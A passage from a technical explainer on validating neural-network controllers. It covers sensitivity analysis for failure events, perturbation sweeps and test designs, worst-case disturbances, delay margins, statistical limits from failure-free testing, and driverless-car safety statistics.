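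Monte Carlo filtering tests each input separately, so it can miss inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose a run passes if two independent inputs, both symmetric around zero, have the same sign, and fails otherwise. Each value of either input is then equally likely to lead to a pass or a failure, so the Smirnov statistic is zero for both inputs, even though together they determine the result of every run. Ratto and colleagues use this example and warn that an insignificant result doesn't show that an input has no influence. Plotting pairs of inputs reveals some combinations but can miss more complicated ones.

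Reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis deals with combinations by applying the variance-based methods of the previous section to the failure event itself. The output is now 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes. Its mean is the failure probability p and its variance is p(1 − p). The first-order target index of input i is

T_i = Var(P(failure | x_i)) / [p(1 − p)],

which measures how much the probability of failure changes when x_i is known. In the example with the two signs this index is 0 for each input, but the total target index, which includes combinations, is 1.

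*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) illustrates the difference between ordinary and target sensitivity analysis with a river behind a dyke. An ordinary analysis measures how much each input influences the water level, whereas a target analysis measures how much each input influences whether a flood occurs. The results can differ because a rare failure often requires several inputs to be unfavourable at once. In another of the paper's examples, a failure occurs when the sum of three independent, normally distributed inputs exceeds a threshold. Each input accounts for a third of the variance of the sum. But if only one run in a thousand exceeds the threshold, each input on its own accounts for about 2% of the variance of the failure event, and nearly all the rest comes from combinations of inputs.

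Il Idrissi and colleagues therefore proposed target Shapley effects, which divide the variance of the failure event among the inputs, whether or not the inputs are correlated. In the example with three inputs, each input has a target Shapley effect of one third at every threshold. These effects are easier to read than a long list of combinations, but they do not show whether an input acts alone, in combination with others or through correlation.

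In the river model, the water rises above the dyke in about 4.5 of every 1,000 cases. Earlier studies of the water level identified the flow rate and the downstream river level as the main influences. For the flood event, Il Idrissi and colleagues estimated shares of 24% for the flow rate, 23% for the friction of the river bed and 17% for the downstream level. The other three inputs had shares of about 12% each, which they attribute to combinations of inputs.

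The 12% share attributed to the length of the river stretch is hard to believe, because the length varies by only 10 m in 5 km, which changes the water depth by a few millimetres. The figure is probably an error caused by the estimation method, which replaced exact sampling with the nearest neighbours of each point in a fixed set of runs. Later work confirms that this method works poorly when failures are rare.

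### Why the analysis needs failures first

Estimating a target index requires failed runs, which can be very hard to obtain under the operating distribution. If Thompson and colleagues had drawn 487 starts for the carriage from its service conditions, they would most likely have seen no failures, since the expected number is 0.012. Every output would then be 0, so the variance of the failure event would also be 0 and the target indices would be undefined.

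Ordinary random sampling needs about 10^(r+2) runs to estimate a failure probability of 10^(−r) to within 10%. For the carriage this means about 4 million runs. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and Morio, 2022) reduces the number of runs needed with importance sampling, which draws dangerous cases more often than they occur and corrects for this with weights. If engineers have already used importance sampling to estimate the failure probability, they can estimate the target Shapley effects from the same runs. This version still relies on nearest neighbours and works poorly with more than about ten inputs.

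*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) replaces the nearest neighbours with a comparison of two probability densities. Let f(x) be the density of an input, or a group of inputs, in service, and let f(x | failure) be its density among the failed runs. Their ratio measures how over-represented each value is among the failures. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of failure at a given x is p times this ratio. The target index of the input or group, including any combinations within the group, is then

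T = p/(1 − p) × (E[f(x | failure) / f(x)] − 1),

where the average E runs over the failed runs only.

The carriage is simple enough to work this out by hand. Every position error above 2.025 m leads to failure, so such errors are 1/p, or about 39,000, times as common among the failures as in service. The average ratio is therefore 1/p, and the target index of e is exactly 1. The wind has the same distribution in both groups, so its ratio is 1 and its index is 0. By contrast, the ordinary indices for the command were 0.86 and 0.14.

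In real problems, the analyst has to estimate both p and f(x | failure) from data, so the failures have to be collected first. The 2026 method starts with an estimate of the failure probability and a set of failed runs, and fits a density to those runs. It then estimates the index for many groups of inputs and averages the contributions over random orders. These steps require no further simulation, but the initial set of failures has to be large. In a test with 30 correlated inputs and a failure probability of about one in a thousand, the estimates stabilized once the set contained 5,000 to 6,000 failures. Ordinary sampling would take around 5 million runs to produce 5,000 failures in that test, and nearly 200 million for the carriage.

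With 5,000 failures and 100 random orders, the method gave mostly accurate results for the 30 inputs in about an hour and a half on a desktop computer. It was less accurate on a model of how fast a forest fire spreads. That model had 10 inputs and a failure probability of about one in 10,000, and the test used 5,400 failures. Three ways of fitting the density gave similar answers, but all missed the reference values. The paper suggests that all three may have made a similar error because the input distributions were complicated, or that the sample of orders was unsuitable. Its error bounds don't account for the first problem, because they measure the scatter of the estimates and not the bias from a badly fitted density. None of the paper's examples is a neural-network controller.

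### Sensitivity, safety and cause

A sensitivity can be wrong only in relation to what the controller should do at that point, so the engineer needs a requirement or a reference controller to compare it with. A high sensitivity is not necessarily a fault, and a low one can be harmful. For example, the controller's strong response to wind keeps the wind from moving the carriage. Without the term −w, the command would not respond to wind, and a steady wind of 0.1 m/s would hold the carriage 0.2 m from its target. In the reactor, too, the controllers that reacted most strongly to temperature errors were the stable ones.

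An index for the failure event is more relevant to safety, but it still measures association. Il Idrissi and colleagues show this with a formula that has three inputs. They add a fourth quantity that the formula does not use but that is correlated with the most important input. As this correlation grows, so does the fourth quantity's target Shapley effect, although changing that quantity alone would never change the result. They advise analysts to examine the correlations beforehand and to make sure that no such quantity is among the inputs.

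The carriage shows how misleading this can become. Suppose again that the wind has already pushed the carriage, giving e and w a correlation of 0.8. With enough runs from service conditions, the two methods give these values:

| Measure of association with failure | Position error e | Wind w |
|---|---|---|
| Smirnov statistic, independent inputs | 1 | 0 |
| Target Shapley effect, independent inputs | 1 | 0 |
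| Smirnov statistic, correlation 0.8 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Target Shapley effect, correlation 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Monte Carlo filtering now points to the wind almost as strongly as to the position. About 99% of the failed runs have a wind above 0.2 m/s, compared with 2% of the other runs. The target Shapley effect of the wind stays small because only about one run in 900 fails even in such winds, so knowing the wind barely helps predict a failure. Both measures are correct, but neither shows how the controller uses the wind reading.

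To settle this, the tester can repeat the failed runs from the same starting positions with the wind set to zero. They all fail again, so although the wind may have carried the carriage to a dangerous starting point, it doesn't affect the outcome from there. If the tester instead removes the spike from the network and leaves the wind unchanged, every run succeeds. Thompson and colleagues experimented in the same way when they removed the networks from the F-15 model and later limited the value entering the exponential.

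## What do sweeps of disturbed inputs reveal?

A perturbation sweep makes planned changes to a controller's test conditions, such as removing the wind from the carriage's runs, but it doesn't need a failed run to start from. The engineer chooses which quantities to disturb, by how much and in what combinations, and scores every run against the requirements.

### What to disturb and what to score

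Sensor readings can be noisy, carry a constant error (a bias), arrive late, freeze or vanish, and actuators can jam. The plant can be heavier or less stable than its model, and the surroundings can add wind, darkness or glare. Weiser's *Verification and Clearance of a Flight Control System* sets out a sweep for a solar-powered aircraft at the German Aerospace Center. The aircraft has a wingspan of 27 m and a take-off weight of about 136 kg. Its controller is conventional, but the same plan would work for a neural network.

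Weiser simulates gusts of three lengths and four directions. He also simulates faults, which include a stuck aileron, a rudder at full deflection and a loss of air data. He repeats the scenarios at three altitudes and four airspeeds. The ranges involve judgement. For example, he used half the gust speeds given in the certification rules because the aircraft will fly rarely and only in closely watched weather.

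A run fails if the aircraft goes outside its limits, such as a load factor between −1 and 2 g. In the gust tests, a run also fails if the aircraft reacts more strongly with the controller than without it. Between 4 and 5% of the runs failed, but some of these failures were scoring errors. In those cases, the software that protects the aircraft from dangerous speeds had overridden a command, as intended, and the scoring program counted this as poor tracking.

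Whether a sweep of the carriage finds anything depends on what the tester scores. Suppose the tester uses 13 values of the position error, from −3 to 3 m at intervals of 0.5 m, with no wind. In an open-loop test, all 13 commands lie exactly on the line u = −0.5e, because no test point falls inside the spike between 2.00 and 2.10 m. In closed loop, the runs that start at 2.5 and 3.0 m have to cross the spike, and both get stuck at 2.074 m.

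### Combining disturbances

The plan with the fewest runs changes one factor at a time and leaves the others at their normal values. It misses failures that need two changes at once. For example, suppose the carriage must stop within 0.2 m of the target and its position sensor reads 0.15 m too high. With this fault, a carriage that starts at 1 m stops 0.15 m from the target, which is acceptable. A carriage that starts at 1.9 m with an accurate sensor reaches the target. But if it starts at 1.9 m with the faulty sensor, the reading is 2.05 m, at the tip of the spike. The carriage then moves away from the target and stops at 1.924 m.

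A full grid tests every combination of settings, so its size is the number of settings per factor raised to the power of the number of factors. Six factors with five settings each need 5⁶ = 15,625 runs. In He and Schumann's *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, one simulated taxi run takes about three minutes. At that rate, this grid would take 33 days on one simulator, and a grid with eight factors would take more than two years.

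Thompson and colleagues used a three-way design for the F-15 model instead of a full grid. A t-way design, or covering array, includes every combination of settings for any t factors. Each run sets all the factors, so it covers many of these combinations at once. In an example from *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), four software options with three, three, two and two settings have 36 combinations, but nine tests cover every pair of settings. According to *SeqTG* (2026), pairwise designs are particularly popular in industry, although finding the smallest design under realistic constraints is computationally hard.

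To build a Latin hypercube of n runs, the engineer divides each factor's range into n slices, uses each slice once, and pairs the slices of different factors at random. Each factor then takes n different values, but a given pair of slices may never be tested together.

The next table compares these plans for six factors with five settings each. For the Latin hypercube, the table groups the values into five equal bins and gives averages.

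| Plan | Runs | Time at 3 minutes each | Pairs of settings tested | Triples of settings tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 25 | 1¼ hours | 36% | 10% |
| Latin hypercube | 25 | 1¼ hours | 71% | 19% |
| Pairwise | 25 | 1¼ hours | 100% | 20% |
| Three-way | 125 | 6¼ hours | 100% | 100% |
| Full grid | 15,625 | 33 days | 100% | 100% |

In this case the pairwise plan requires no more tests than changing one factor at a time, but it leaves 80% of the triples untested. *TestifAI* (2026), on testing deep-learning systems, points out that the approach assumes most failures depend on only a few factors. That assumption comes from experience with conventional software, and a trained network may well violate it, since each of its units can combine all the inputs.

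The guarantee also depends on what the engineer counts as one factor, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) shows for systems that answer questions about images. For example, if each of Weiser's 12 gusts is one setting of a single factor, a pairwise design includes every gust at all three altitudes, which takes 36 runs. If gust length and direction are separate factors, 12 runs cover all the pairs, but each gust occurs at only one altitude.

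### A network that taxis an aircraft

Researchers at NASA and Boeing applied sweeps to a network used to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway centreline. *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, by He, Yu and colleagues, describes the setup. The network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its heading error. A conventional proportional controller turns these estimates into a rudder command, which also steers the front wheel. A flight simulator supplies the images and the aircraft's response, so the tests are closed-loop. Each run is scored by the aircraft's greatest distance from the centreline.

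One sweep varied the camera's brightness and contrast, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Every run began at the same position and heading and lasted 1,500 steps, with one image per step. The aircraft stayed close to the centreline at normal settings and strayed far from it when the images were overexposed or washed out. The boundary between good and bad settings was not a straight line, so separate limits on brightness and contrast would exclude some safe combinations or admit some unsafe ones.

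Most of the failed runs ended in the grass to the left of the runway. In one failed run, the aircraft never left the starting point because it had run out of fuel. The raw score includes this run as a failure, although the camera did not cause it.

He and colleagues also report runs in clear weather at different times of day, with a limit of 40 feet from the centreline. The network had trained on images from 9 AM. The success rate was high from about 9 AM to 1 PM and lower earlier in the morning, when the images were darker. It fell sharply after 1 PM, when part of the wing cast a shadow on the runway. He and colleagues think the shadow confused the network. Repeating the afternoon runs with the shadow removed would test this explanation.

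The problem arose under ordinary afternoon conditions. The brightness and contrast sweep could not have revealed it, because changing those settings alters the whole image and never adds a dark shape across the runway. To find it, the testers had to vary its physical cause, the position of the sun.

Another sweep placed a black square of 10 pixels on the image to imitate dirt or an insect on the lens. The square could make the aircraft stray much further when it covered certain areas, mainly in the upper left of the image, close to the horizon and near the aircraft's front wheel. It made little difference in most positions, so a test at a single position would probably have found nothing.

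He and Schumann later made the same map for two networks. The first performed better overall, but dirt in a few positions prevented it from working. The second performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. He and Schumann therefore propose a monitor that switches to the second network when it detects dirt in one of those positions.

He and Schumann also tested each network on its own. The first had a small bias on one side of the centreline, and the second made substantial errors when the aircraft was far to the other side. Both still steered satisfactorily in closed loop, which He and Schumann attribute to the robustness of the conventional controller. In the driving study by Ul Haq and colleagues, nearly all the disagreements between the two kinds of test were cases where the network did well on its own but poorly in closed loop.

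### Placing tests near the boundary

Because the runs are so slow, it makes sense to concentrate them where the result is uncertain. He et al. use active learning, in which a program uses the results so far to choose each new test. The program fits a surrogate to the completed runs. The surrogate divides the input space into regions, with a simple model in each. It keeps many such divisions, and their disagreement indicates how uncertain a prediction is. The program then rates possible new tests, runs the most informative ones in the simulator and updates the surrogate.

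While standard ratings favour parts of the input space with few tests, He and colleagues prioritise points near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe runs. They say this keeps the number of runs very low, but give no count for the taxiing tests.

The carriage's 13-point closed-loop sweep has a pass at 2.0 m and a failure at 2.5 m, so there is a boundary between them. Repeatedly testing the midpoint and halving the interval gives failures at 2.25, 2.125, 2.0625 and 2.031 m and a pass at 2.016 m. These five runs locate the boundary to within 1.6 cm. An even grid with the same spacing over the whole domain would need 385 runs.

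The method refines a boundary that earlier runs have revealed, so it has much less information to use when all the results look alike. For example, nothing in the carriage's open-loop sweep would lead it to test the spike.

### Random noise and worst-case disturbances

Disturbances within the same size limit can follow different patterns over time. Suppose the carriage's position reading may be wrong by up to 0.15 m. One tester adds a new random error, drawn uniformly from −0.15 to 0.15 m, to each of the thousand readings taken per second. Another looks for the worst error within the same limit, which for the carriage is a constant +0.15 m.

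| Error in the position reading | Starts from which the carriage gets stuck |
|---|---|
| None | above 2.025 m |
| Random, up to 0.15 m either way | none |
| Constant, +0.15 m | above 1.875 m |

Random noise in the readings prevents the fault. The noisy readings cover a band 0.3 m wide, three times the width of the spike, so the spike adds at most a third of a metre per second to the average command. This is too little to stop the carriage, because the rest of the command drives it towards the target at about 1 m/s. Any random error of more than about 5 cm either way has the same effect. A tester who always added noise to make the test harder would therefore never find the fault.

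Evidence from learned controllers points the same way but is patchy. *CCLab* (2026) tests programs that decide how fast a computer sends data over a network. An attacker who altered one of the programs' measurements within a fixed range could push them towards lower use of the connection or longer delays, while random changes within the same range gave no such control. *BadWAM* (2026) attacks robot controllers through their camera images. Its optimised disturbances were concentrated along edges in the image, unlike random noise under the same limit on each pixel. Small changes in the robots' actions added up over the run rather than causing immediate failure.

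Weiser tested a conventional controller with a program that searched for the gust, flight condition and aerodynamic errors that would stress the aircraft most. The search reached a load factor of 2.39 g, above the 2 g limit, and also found cases that broke the stall and overspeed limits. Weiser then ran 12,000 simulations with random gusts and flight conditions from almost the same ranges, 9,000 of them with the aerodynamic errors that the search had found. None was as bad as the worst cases from the search, and no random run with normal aerodynamic values broke the stall or overspeed limit.

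A controller that is robust to worst-case disturbances isn't necessarily robust to random ones. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), random observation errors with a radius of 0.05 changed one driving controller's commands by no more than 0.15. Such errors sometimes changed another controller's commands by more than 0.2, although that controller was robust to disturbances aimed at its policy. The paper describes such deviations as unlikely to be dangerous, but unpleasant for passengers.

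A worst-case input sequence also has to be physically possible. An optimiser that can alter each reading independently may produce a sequence that no real machine would generate, such as a position that jumps back and forth while the speed stays constant. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) argues that checking this requires running or modelling the entire closed loop, because each action changes the later observations. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) disturb the plant instead of the readings. They train a second network to make flying harder by changing six aerodynamic coefficients, and use flight data to limit the size and speed of these changes. Controllers trained against this network were more robust than those trained with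 random changes.

### Frequency and delay

A disturbance that is harmless when it changes slowly can be amplified when it changes at certain rates. To find these rates, engineers vary an input as a sine wave, raise the frequency step by step, and measure the size of the response and how far it lags the input.

Hartmann, Stranghöner and Neumann (2025) ran such a sweep on real hardware in *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control of an Industrial-Grade 6D Magnetic Levitation System*. Their network, trained to imitate the manufacturer's controller, keeps a plate floating above a set of coils by issuing new current commands 4,000 times a second. They moved the desired position by 0.5 mm, or the desired angle by 0.5°, along one axis at a time and at frequencies from 0.1 to 25.6 Hz. The plate remained stable throughout and followed with little lag below 1 Hz. At higher frequencies, the network generally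 lagged more and amplified the motion more than the manufacturer's controller did, especially in rotation about the vertical axis.

The network also recovered from sudden jumps of up to 0.8 mm or 0.8° in all six axes at once, and held the plate steady with loads of up to 325 g, although it had never trained with a load. These results are encouraging for an unstable plant. With a linear controller, the response to a sine wave of one size would predict the response to any other size. The neural network is not linear, so the frequency test applies only to movements of about half a millimetre or half a degree.

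Hartmann and colleagues did not report a test with added delay, which would be useful here. In a million executions, the network's slowest calculation took 242 microseconds, and each control cycle allows 250. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) recommends that a loop should tolerate an extra delay of at least one cycle. It calculates the tolerable delay, called the delay margin, as

Δτ = Δφ / ω,

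where Δφ is the phase margin in radians and ω is the frequency, in radians per second, at which the loop's amplification falls to 1. If this happens at several frequencies, the smallest result counts.

Near the carriage's target, the phase margin is π/2 and ω is 0.5, so the loop tolerates a delay of up to 3.1 seconds. At the wrong resting place, 2.074 m, the slope of the command is −40.5 and the delay margin is 0.039 seconds. The gain and phase margins are the same at both places, but the delay margins differ by a factor of 81.

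A carriage that starts at 2.5 m fails to reach the target when there is no delay, but reaches it when every command arrives 0.1 seconds late. With the delay, the carriage has already crossed the spike by the time the spike affects its motion, and the late commands only slow it briefly just below 2 m. A sweep with delays of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 seconds would therefore pass and miss the failure. Sweeps should include the undisturbed case and small disturbances as well as large ones, because a controller that passes under a large disturbance may still fail under a smaller one or none at all.

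Calculation can replace some of these tests. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) uses a disk margin, which requires the controller to stabilise every plant within a specified distance of the model. A disk margin covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase, whereas the classical margins cover a change in only one at a time.

### Robustness curves

Plotting the score against the size of the disturbance shows how quickly performance deteriorates. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, define such a curve for random noise. They scale the noise to the spread of each input, so that σ = 0.1 means noise with a tenth of that input's standard deviation. For each σ they find the smallest error θ that satisfies

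P(mean squared error ≤ θ) ≥ 0.95,

and divide it by the error without noise. A value of 2 means that, with at least 95% probability, the noise no more than doubles the error.

None of the five data sets used to test the networks involves a controller. With noise on every pixel, the error of a network that reads handwritten digits doubled at σ = 0.15. The error of a network that predicts heart disease had not quite doubled even at σ = 1.

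Levene and Harris also mark the "knee" of each curve, where it starts to bend upwards most sharply. For two of their data sets, the knee is a poor warning sign. In a network fitted to cancer death rates, the error doubles at σ = 0.055, a lower noise level than for any other network tested, but the knee comes at σ = 0.41, when the error is almost 18 times its original value. Their overall index still ranks this network as the most robust of the five, because it rescales every curve to the same height, which removes differences in how much the error grows. An engineer would do better to read off the noise level at which a stated requirement fails.

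Researchers also plot curves like these for controllers in closed loop. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (2025) adds random noise to the measured state at six levels from 0 to 0.5 and averages the reward over ten networks with ten runs each. At the higher noise levels, networks with coarsely rounded numbers performed at least as well as full-precision ones, possibly because rounding filters out small errors.

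*Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) runs an equivalent sweep with disturbances chosen to harm performance. One method computes the slope of the network's loss with respect to each input and shifts every input by ε in the direction that increases the loss. For a simulated one-legged hopper, the reward fell almost to zero once ε reached 0.5. A simulated running robot still earned a moderate reward of around 1,500 at ε = 2.

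### After a clean sweep

If all 25 runs of the pairwise plan pass, and the simulator always gives the same result for the same inputs, then no tested setting or pair of settings is enough on its own to cause a failure. The plan had only a 20% chance of including a failure that needs three particular settings, and a 4% chance of including one that needs four. The plan doesn't test values between the chosen settings, and its pass rate doesn't give the probability of failure, because the engineer chose the settings without regard to how often they occur.

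Any conclusion about untested combinations therefore needs an assumption about how the system behaves between the tests. In *Towards Validation of an Adaptive Flight Control Simulation Using Statistical Emulation*, He, Lee and Davies make that assumption explicit and check it. They fitted a statistical model to 867 simulated flights of a controller whose networks keep learning during flight, then used it to predict the results of 100 others. The model missed 3 of the 62 failures and wrongly predicted failure for 8 of the 38 successful flights.

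More than half of those flights failed, so the model had plenty of examples on both sides of the boundary. If every run in a sweep passes, a model fitted to the results will predict a pass everywhere. A continuous score, such as the greatest distance from the centreline, is more useful than a pass/fail result because it shows how close each run came to failing. Even a continuous score gives no warning for the carriage, whose final position jumps by more than two metres at the boundary.

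## How much does a run of tests without failure prove?

A test of how often a controller fails in service has to draw its conditions at random from the operating distribution, which a sweep does not do. Suppose a tester does this for the carriage and sees 10,000 runs in a row succeed. The carriage's true failure probability is about 2.6 in 100,000, so 10,000 runs have a 77% chance of producing no failures.

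### The rule of three

If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, then all n runs pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean result would have a chance of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for a hundred runs or more the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The next table applies it to the carriage.

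| Runs | Chance that all of them pass | 95% upper limit if they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97% | 1 failure in 330 runs |
| 10,000 | 77% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 39,000 | 37% | 1 in 13,000 |
| 117,000 | 5% | 1 in 39,000 |

After 10,000 runs without a failure, the limit is still 12 times the carriage's real failure probability. The tester needs about 117,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If each run took three minutes, as in He and Schumann's taxi simulations, one simulator would need eight months.

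The 95% confidence level means that, whatever the true failure probability is, the method gives a limit below it at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this carriage's failure probability has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on what the engineer believed before the tests.

The 95% confidence level is a convention. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report on autonomous vehicles, note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for components. At 50% the limit is 0.7/n, so the same failure-free runs appear to support a claim four times as strong.

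### When some runs fail

With k failures in n runs, the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a chance of 5%:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. For k = 0 this is the equation above. The exact two-sided interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, allows 2.5% at each end instead. Its lower limit is the value of p at which k or more failures would have a chance of 2.5%. With no failures, its upper limit is 3.7/n, so anyone comparing two reports should check which version each one uses.

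| Failures | 95% upper limit (one-sided) | Runs needed to show fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7,800 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17,000 |

The tester has to choose one of these plans before starting. Suppose the tester plans 3,000 runs, sees one failure and extends the test to 4,700. A controller with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 then has a 7.6% chance of being accepted instead of 5%, and each further extension raises that chance.

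Failures also make the estimate more precise because they add a lower limit. A million runs of the carriage would produce about 26 failures. With 26 failures, the exact interval is 17 to 38 per million, which is narrow enough for most engineering decisions.

### One failure in a billion hours

For a controller that runs continuously, the failure rate per hour is the natural measure. If the rate is a constant λ, the controller survives T hours with probability e^(−λT), so T hours without failure give an upper limit of 3/T on λ.

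Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for civil airliners, although it formally excludes software faults. The requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

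Supporting this figure at 95% confidence requires about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. Running day and night, that would take 342,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach a similar result for a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. They consider a test that should accept such a system and reject one that fails ten times as often. If the test stops at the first failure and wrongly rejects only 5% of good systems, it has a more than even chance of accepting the bad system. Waiting for three failures reduces that chance to one or two percent, but the test then takes about 342 years with 10,000 copies of the system.

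They also consider faster testing, which helps for slow systems. A program that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, needs about 1.3 years of testing to reach the first expected failure. But a digital flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so it has far more chances to fail in each hour of service.

Simulators have become much faster since 1993. Ten thousand simulated machines, each running at 100 times real speed, would cover 3 billion hours in about four months. The limit would then apply only to the simulated machine. To apply it to the real one, the engineer would have to know that the simulator includes everything that causes a failure once in a billion hours, and no practical amount of real operation could confirm that.

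Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem either. In figures Littlewood and Strigini give from tests of a command and control system, the total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and those that remain are harder to find and matter less individually. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

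Butler and Finelli extrapolated such a trend for a small experimental program. Its failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion requirement after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

### What a prior belief can add

These limits use only the test results. Engineers usually also know something about the design and earlier controllers, and Bayesian statistics can take this knowledge into account. The engineer states a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, and then updates it with the results.

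Littlewood and Strigini use a family of priors with two parameters, a and b. After t₀ clean hours, the probability of surviving another t hours is

[(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ.

They represent complete ignorance by a formula equivalent to a = 1 and b = 0, which gives a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) that a controller will run for another t hours without failure after t₀ hours without one. This is one half when t equals t₀, so a controller that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has even odds of running for another 1,000. To have even odds of surviving another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without failure.

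The prior's b has the same effect as b additional hours of running without failure. When a = 1, the median time to failure is b hours before the test and b + t₀ hours afterwards. If the engineer wants a median of a million hours and can test for 1,000, b has to be 999,000, so the engineer must have believed almost the whole claim before testing began. Littlewood and Strigini draw the same conclusion from an example with these figures.

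Such a strong belief needs evidence of its own, which might come from the developer's record on earlier projects. If a company has met its reliability target in all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next project will fall short. Littlewood and Strigini think even this estimate is probably optimistic, because it treats the new project as typical of the earlier ones.

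A full prior also requires more detail than engineers can justify, since they have to give a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement, for example that the engineer is 90% sure that p is at most ε. It then gives the least favourable result across all priors that fit the statement.

Let θ be the engineer's initial confidence, here 0.9, and let L be the limit the engineer wants to claim, which is larger than ε. In the worst case, all the probability that p is at most ε sits exactly at ε, and the remaining probability sits just above L. After n clean runs, the confidence that p is at most L is therefore at least

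θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ].

If L equals ε, the powers cancel and the guaranteed confidence stays at θ, no matter how many runs pass. Runs without failure can raise the guaranteed confidence only for a claim weaker than the one in the prior.

For the carriage, suppose the engineer is 90% sure that it fails at most once in 100,000 runs, and wants to be 95% sure that it fails at most once in 50,000. The formula requires about 75,000 runs without a failure, half the 150,000 required by the rule of three. But the carriage actually fails once in 39,000 runs, so both the prior and the claim are wrong. The shorter test has a 15% chance of finding no failures and supporting the false claim, compared with 2% for the longer one. The prior therefore has to be as trustworthy as the runs it replaces.

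Analysts sometimes argue that a conventional safety program may be perfect, meaning ε = 0. A perfect program passes every test, so a run without failures strongly favours this possibility. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) doubt that the argument carries over to machine learning. They argue that failures of learned models are too easy to find for a perfect model to be likely in a real application.

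### What driverless fleets have shown

Kalra and Paddock applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

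A real fleet will probably be involved in some deaths, and comparing it with human drivers then takes many more miles. If its death rate were 20% below the human rate, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, it would need 161 million miles.

Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. The counts below are derived from the percentages and differences it publishes, and the intervals are calculated as if the human crash rate were known exactly.

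| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 15–21% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 15–23% |
| A serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 1–15% |

All three outcomes are now frequent enough to judge across the whole fleet. Three serious crashes would be too few to estimate Waymo's own rate precisely, but human drivers would have had so many more that the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

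In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles, which its table reports as a 100% reduction. At the human rate, we would expect about 1.9 over that distance, with a 15% chance of none. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.35 serious crashes per million miles. That is higher than the human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta record doesn't show that Waymo's rate is lower.

Deaths are still too rare to judge the fleet's safety by them alone. Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them as a separate category. Its mileage is just short of the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure assumes no deaths, and the human death rate behind it covers all roads and vehicles, including freeways and motorcycles. Even if the fleet's true death rate were 80% below that human rate, the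 fleet would need to drive about 580 million miles to have an 87% chance of showing that its rate was lower.

The company made these comparisons itself, although it used crash reports that it must file with the federal road safety agency. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, covers about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. In Austin, where the sample was small, it found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers.

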